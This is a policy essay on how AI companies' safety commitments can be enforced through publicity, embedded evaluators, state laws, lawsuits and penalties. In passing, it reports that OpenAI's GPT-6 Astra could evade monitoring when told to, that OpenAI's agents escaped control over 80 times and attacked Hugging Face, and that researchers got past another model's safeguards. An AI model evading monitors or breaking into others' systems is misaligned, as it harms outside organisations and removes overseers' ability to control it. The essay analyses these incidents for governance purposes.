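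People also respond more strongly to one identified victim than to statistics. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic gave participants $5 and invited them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about one named girl gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of people gave $1.14. Critics of AI releases usually have only estimated statistics to cite.

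If enforcement follows visible harm, companies will learn to prevent the harms that are easy to show in pictures. They may strengthen their image filters and neglect safeguards against rarer and deadlier misuse. Critics can make an invisible risk somewhat easier to grasp by demonstrating it, as Amazon's researchers did when they got around Fable's safeguards. But demonstrating a biological danger could teach someone how to cause it.

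### When publicity makes violations look normal

Watchdogs publicise violations to shame companies into compliance. But if they show that violations are common, they may also persuade companies that breaking the norm is not unusual. In a study by Bicchieri and colleagues, students became less generous after seeing others take money from a charity, and a list of broken promises could affect developers in the same way.

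The best-known test of this problem was run in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors were taking pieces of fossilised wood. The psychologist Robert Cialdini describes the experiment in *Crafting Normative Messages to Protect the Environment* (2003). The researchers placed marked pieces of wood along the paths and varied the signs at the entrance. One sign told visitors that many people before them had taken wood, and showed three people doing it. Another asked visitors not to take any, and showed one thief with a red bar across the picture.

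Visitors stole 7.92% of the marked pieces when they saw the first sign and 1.67% when they saw the second. *Yes!* (2008), a popular book by Cialdini, Goldstein and Martin, gives a rate of 2.92% with no sign. By that figure, the sign about widespread theft nearly tripled the theft it was meant to discourage.

Much of the publicity about AI commitments resembles the first sign. In 2025, the Midas Project announced that most of the Seoul signatories had fallen short. It could have reported from the same results that six companies had publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, and then named the ten that had not. A developer reading that version would learn that compliance was possible and that failure would attract attention.

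Rankings can also weaken the efforts of companies that do well. Schultz and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, told households in California how much electricity their neighbours used, and those that had been using less than average began to use more. When the researchers added a smiling face to the message to show approval, the increase disappeared. A developer that scores 80% on its White House commitments, when the average is 53%, might likewise put less effort into keeping them. A C+ for the best company is less likely to have that effect, because the grade conveys disapproval as well as a rank.

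This research is a limited guide to AI companies because park visitors knew little about what others did until they read a sign, whereas frontier developers watch each other closely and would notice most violations without a watchdog's help. Publicizing violations may do more to change the beliefs of people who follow the industry less closely, such as new employees, officials and developers in other countries.

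Watchdogs also cannot solve the problem by describing an industry as more compliant than it is. By July 2026, four leading developers had weakened their pledges to pause, and concealing this would have protected them from criticism. Watchdogs can instead change the emphasis by describing a particular breach, saying who objected to it and naming a comparable company that kept the rule. This may help only partly, since the students mostly ignored good examples.

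### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

All of these efforts have too little information beyond what companies choose to publish. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies, which could make violations easier to detect.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six members of METR's staff had received access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

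OpenAI divided the work among METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an organisation to delay a report.

Such access would have helped in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, because an evaluator inside OpenAI could have examined the tests of long-range autonomy and asked staff how they had understood the framework before the launch. The evaluator could not have decided what the rule should mean, because nobody has given evaluators that authority. The other three disputes involved Google and xAI, which these arrangements do not cover.

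Restrictions on publishing matter most when a report is unfavourable. A redaction can protect a trade secret or remove the one figure that shows a breach, and readers may be unable to tell which. Evaluators could reduce this problem by marking every redaction and saying whether it affects their conclusions. Delaying a report can do as much damage, since a company can release a model and win customers in a few weeks. The effects of limits on scope are even harder to notice, because an evaluator may never learn about a problem outside its assignment.

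Evaluators also need employees to speak to them frankly. OpenAI staff may hesitate after the October dismissals, which came a month before the company announced its agreements.

METR's presence at both companies could eventually help with competitor clauses. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival's safeguards are weaker before it lowers its own, and METR may soon know more about Anthropic's safeguards than OpenAI could. Confidentiality would presumably stop METR from sharing details. But if both companies agreed, METR could publish a simple statement on whether each had followed its own framework, which would give the other some reason to keep its safeguards in place.

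Even a perfect evaluator can only compare a company's conduct with the rules that apply to it. Gallagher argues that an audit is of little use when the company has written rules that are easy to pass, and contrasts this with US accounting, where an independent board sets the standards under a federal regulator's supervision. Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is limited in a similar way, because those examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR needs Anthropic's permission to be there and can only publish what it finds.

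## Lawsuits and legal penalties

A court can make a company pay, hand over documents or change how it works, while an outside evaluator can only publish what it finds. Court rulings can also make a norm more precise, as they did with the ban on torture. But the threat of a lawsuit may discourage companies from making specific promises or working with rivals on safety.

### How a promise becomes a legal duty

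A state can enforce the release norm by requiring each company to follow its own published safety framework. A company that violates its framework then breaks the law, and the state doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed. But this approach barely constrains a company whose framework makes few commitments.

Consumer protection law can treat a broken promise as deception. If a company tells customers that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities and then skips the tests, the false statement may be illegal even if no law required the tests. A company can reduce this legal risk by keeping its promises or by making fewer of them.

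General legal duties apply even to a company that has promised nothing. A business that endangers a community may be creating a public nuisance, and one that fails to take reasonable care may be negligent. In principle these duties could reach an outsider such as Moonshot, but a court would have to enforce its judgment abroad. European regulators could not enforce their decisions against Clearview AI. Judges would also have to decide what reasonable care means for a technology with few settled standards.

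Florida combined these approaches in June 2026 when it sued OpenAI, and Sam Altman personally, over ChatGPT. The state alleges deception, negligence and public nuisance, among other things. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that it wants up to $10,000 per violation.

### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish and follow a framework describing how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards and review whether the safeguards are adequate before a release. With each new frontier model, they must publish summaries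 of their risk assessments under the framework, including the results. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

SB 53 legally binds a company to the norm against dangerous releases only as far as the company has written that norm into its own framework. The law sets no level of danger at which a company must withhold a model. A company may also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

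The law is stricter than several of the companies' own policies in how it treats rivals' releases. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers may disregard information that the public can already get elsewhere, but not if the only other source is another AI model. A rival's careless release therefore doesn't reduce the risks that the law covers, although a company could still put a competitor clause in its framework.

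New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Later amendments brought the law closer to California's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred. A new state office can also write rules under the act (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). These rules could eventually make the law depend less on what companies choose to promise.

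Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor to check their compliance every year. The law takes effect in January 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the audits and the duty to have a framework start a year later.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois AI Safety Measures Act |
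|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework, report on new models and incidents | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
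| Who can sue for penalties | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general |

Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, thinks these three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in all three states. That standard may not last. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Trump administration strongly opposed such state laws. In March 2026, according to Gallagher, the White House recommended overriding them without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks.

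### The alleged breach over GPT-6 Astra

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to comply with SB 53. The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. It describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous ability for each risk except manipulation.

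On 14 September Fortune reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's AI safety law, at least three times that year, including with GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no risk tiers in OpenAI's reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 or Astra. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said a newer document explains how its practices fit the legal requirements.

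This reply is fairly convincing for cyberattacks. OpenAI had rated Astra "Critical", and the description of that level closely matches Tier 3 in the legal framework, so a reader could work out the missing rating. The reply is much weaker for loss of control because, as the Midas Project pointed out, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of that risk. A rating for loss of control would also have been informative, because OpenAI had found that Astra could evade monitoring when testers told it to, and the description of Tier 2 includes the ability to evade detection reliably.

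OpenAI could argue that its legal framework never promised to publish a tier for every model. The company says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. But OpenAI also says in the framework that it estimates the probability and severity of losing control, and SB 53 requires a summary of any such assessment when a new model comes out. OpenAI should therefore have published a summary if it made the assessment, and may have broken its framework if it made none.

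This dispute is over how the law applies, and only a court could settle it with a binding ruling. California does not appear to have taken any public action on the allegation. The attorney general's lawsuit two months later concerned a different incident.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face incident

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

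California accuses OpenAI of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by making misleading statements about safety and letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance because the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs its value. The state did not bring either claim under SB 53's penalty section.

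California wants the court to penalize each defendant $2,500 per violation and make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state also seeks an injunction requiring the company to monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

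OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Pusateri also pointed to the company's stronger safeguards and its published reports on the incident. Attorney General Bonta may still act against other developers. In September he said his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

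The court's response to OpenAI's argument could affect the whole industry. If judges measured reasonable care by what other AI developers do, one careless company could lower the legal standard for the rest, much as a competitor clause lowers a voluntary standard. If judges required more than the industry's usual practice, every developer would have a reason to improve. No court had ruled on any of the allegations by early December.

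The case concerns internal testing, so it affects the release norm only indirectly. The complaint contrasts OpenAI's released models, which have safeguards, with experimental ones from which the company removed them. Even a complete victory for California would therefore not settle what safeguards a model needs before release. But it could establish that a developer is liable for misleading people about its precautions, and that reasoning would apply equally to promises about releases.

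Other cases involve products that are already public. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable people at risk. These suits are closer in form to the norm against dangerous releases, but most of the harms they describe are not ones that safety frameworks cover.

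### Whether the penalties are large enough

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the amount multiplied by the chance of paying it is greater than the gain from the violation. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is tiny by this standard. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarised. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes.

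Suppose OpenAI releases a model a month early by skipping a safety assessment, and this raises its revenue for the month by 1%, or about $42 million. If the company has a 25% chance of being fined, the fine has to exceed $167 million to cancel the gain. Even if only a tenth of the extra revenue were profit, that profit would be more than four times SB 53's maximum penalty, so the company would still come out ahead if it were certain to be fined.

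The state could multiply the penalty by proving several violations. If a court counted each missing tier in the Astra dispute as a separate violation, there would be nine (three kinds of risk in each of three reports), and the maximum penalty would be $9 million, which OpenAI earns in about an hour and a half. From 2028, a company that had already broken each of the three state laws could owe $7 million for a single release that broke all three again. Legislators chose these low figures. SB 53's maximum was originally $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

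The penalties in Bonta's suit are harder to estimate because they depend on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it found that each defendant had misled a million customers, and counted each customer as a separate violation, the total would be $5 billion.

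### Injunctions, lost profits and disclosure

An injunction can cost a company much more than a fine because it limits what the company may do. If a court ordered a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue to withdraw a product that brought in 10% of it, the company would lose nearly $290 million in three weeks. The injunction that California seeks would let OpenAI keep selling its models but change how it tests them. Better monitoring and isolation would still cost money and might slow development. If OpenAI refused to comply, it would be in conflict with the court as well as the state.

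Making a company give up its profits, known as disgorgement, also ties the penalty to the size of the gain, but it cannot deter a violation by itself if the company has any chance of getting away with it. In the example of the early release, a company with a 25% chance of losing its $42 million gain would still expect to keep about $31 million. Making the violation no longer worthwhile would take a further penalty of about $125 million if the company were caught. The state would also have to show which profits came from the misconduct, which is difficult when unsafe testing contributes to a model that the company later sells in a safer form.

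Disclosure may be the most useful result in the short term. An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese news article on the suit, reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 losses of control but admitted to more than 80 when investigators asked. Critics, customers and investors could then learn about dozens of incidents they had no other way to discover. Not all were cyberattacks, and the attorney general complains that OpenAI has refused to give details of every incident it knows about. If the case goes ahead, the court could require OpenAI to produce more evidence.

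SB 53 does less to inform the public. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but these summaries, like reports of critical incidents, are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the state will publish an annual summary of the incidents without naming the companies. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report more frankly, but it also keeps rivals and customers from knowing which developer to avoid.

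### Separate documents for legal compliance

Laws that enforce a company's promises also give it a reason to promise less. A pledge to use a particular filter at a particular threshold is easy to enforce, but a company that pledges only "appropriate" safeguards can argue about what that means. A company can keep its detailed policy voluntary and write a more flexible one to comply with the law.

OpenAI and Anthropic both now have separate documents for their voluntary policies and for legal compliance. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework describes its own approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements", and that it uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and a European code of practice. The Frontier Governance Framework includes a version of the release norm, a promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. It also covers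 more kinds of risk than the voluntary policy and has no competitor clause.

But the legal document promises only "appropriate" measures suited to the model and how people will use it, without listing safeguards for each tier. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, critics could point to specific safeguards that the Preparedness Framework seemed to require. The same argument would have been harder to make from the legal document, which OpenAI published three months later. The timing does not show that OpenAI was trying to escape the earlier criticism, because it also had to meet the European requirements.

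Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, and it published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. The voluntary policy promises specific protections, such as filters on dangerous requests. An auditor who checked only the legal document might therefore find full compliance even if Anthropic had broken a more demanding promise in the voluntary policy.

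There is a reasonable case for keeping the documents separate. If every ambitious voluntary pledge became legally binding, companies would have a strong reason to stop making them. Safety methods also change quickly, so a company may want to try a demanding procedure without risking a fine if the procedure proves impractical. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted by Gallagher, thinks it is an advantage that SB 53 leaves the technical details to companies, because legislators cannot yet tell which standards would be best.

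A company that keeps its voluntary policy separate from its legal framework could still face a penalty for claiming to follow the policy while secretly ignoring it, as Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) sets out. SB 53 prohibits any materially false or misleading statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, not only statements about its legal framework. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which protects honest mistakes but also makes it easier for a company to defend a doubtful interpretation.

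Gallagher favours a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark to take the job of writing standards away from the companies. The government would decide what results it wanted, and licensed private organisations would compete to develop ways of achieving and checking them. A developer could then no longer reduce its legal obligations by writing a vaguer policy. A recent Virginia law orders officials to study whether independent organisations could verify AI safety, according to DLA Piper (2026).

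Liability may discourage frank warnings too. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's nearly ten years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that the company understood the danger. It also quotes current and former employees who fear a catastrophic loss of control. This is fair evidence of what OpenAI knew, but lawyers at other developers may conclude that their companies should put fewer concerns in writing. A court could discourage warnings less by counting a warning in the company's favour when the company acted on it.

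### The antitrust suit and the waiver debate

Companies can also be sued for supporting caution together. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which develops Grok. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development.

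US antitrust law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit competition, but not from independently making the same decision. The executives' public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, since the only action any of them promised at the time was to admit outside evaluators. Private messages about when to release models would be much stronger evidence. The subscribers' argument makes some economic sense, because customers who pay for the best available model could lose out if developers agreed to improve their models more slowly.

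The antitrust risk depends on what the companies do together. Sharing a method for detecting jailbreaks carries less risk because each developer remains free to decide what to release. Agreeing to delay releases looks more like a cartel's agreement to restrict output, even if the purpose is to protect the public. A company takes the least risk when it sets its own release policy without consulting rivals. But companies find this kind of commitment the hardest to keep, as Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its own policy showed.

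Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let developers discuss safety. Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the antitrust experts who responded to its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

An antitrust waiver would let developers compare unpublished test results and agree on a common threshold for withholding a model without fearing that a customer would sue. But their meetings would also give the leading companies a chance to discuss prices, or to write safety rules that smaller competitors could not afford. The waiver could reduce that danger if it covered only specified subjects, required a government observer and records of every meeting, and expired unless the government renewed it.

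Guidance would be quicker to issue and easier to correct. Regulators could explain, for example, that developers may share evidence of a dangerous capability but may not agree on launch dates. However, a federal agency's guidance would not necessarily stop private customers from suing, as the subscribers did. The White House accord is similarly limited, because it has no legal force and probably gives its signatories no immunity when they meet to set standards.

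Developers would have less need for a waiver if a law set the same minimum safeguards for all of them, because each could comply without making an agreement with its rivals. The laws in California, New York and Illinois let each developer write its own rules, which it must publish and follow. Two companies can therefore comply with very different safeguards, and the more careful one still has to worry about what the other will release.
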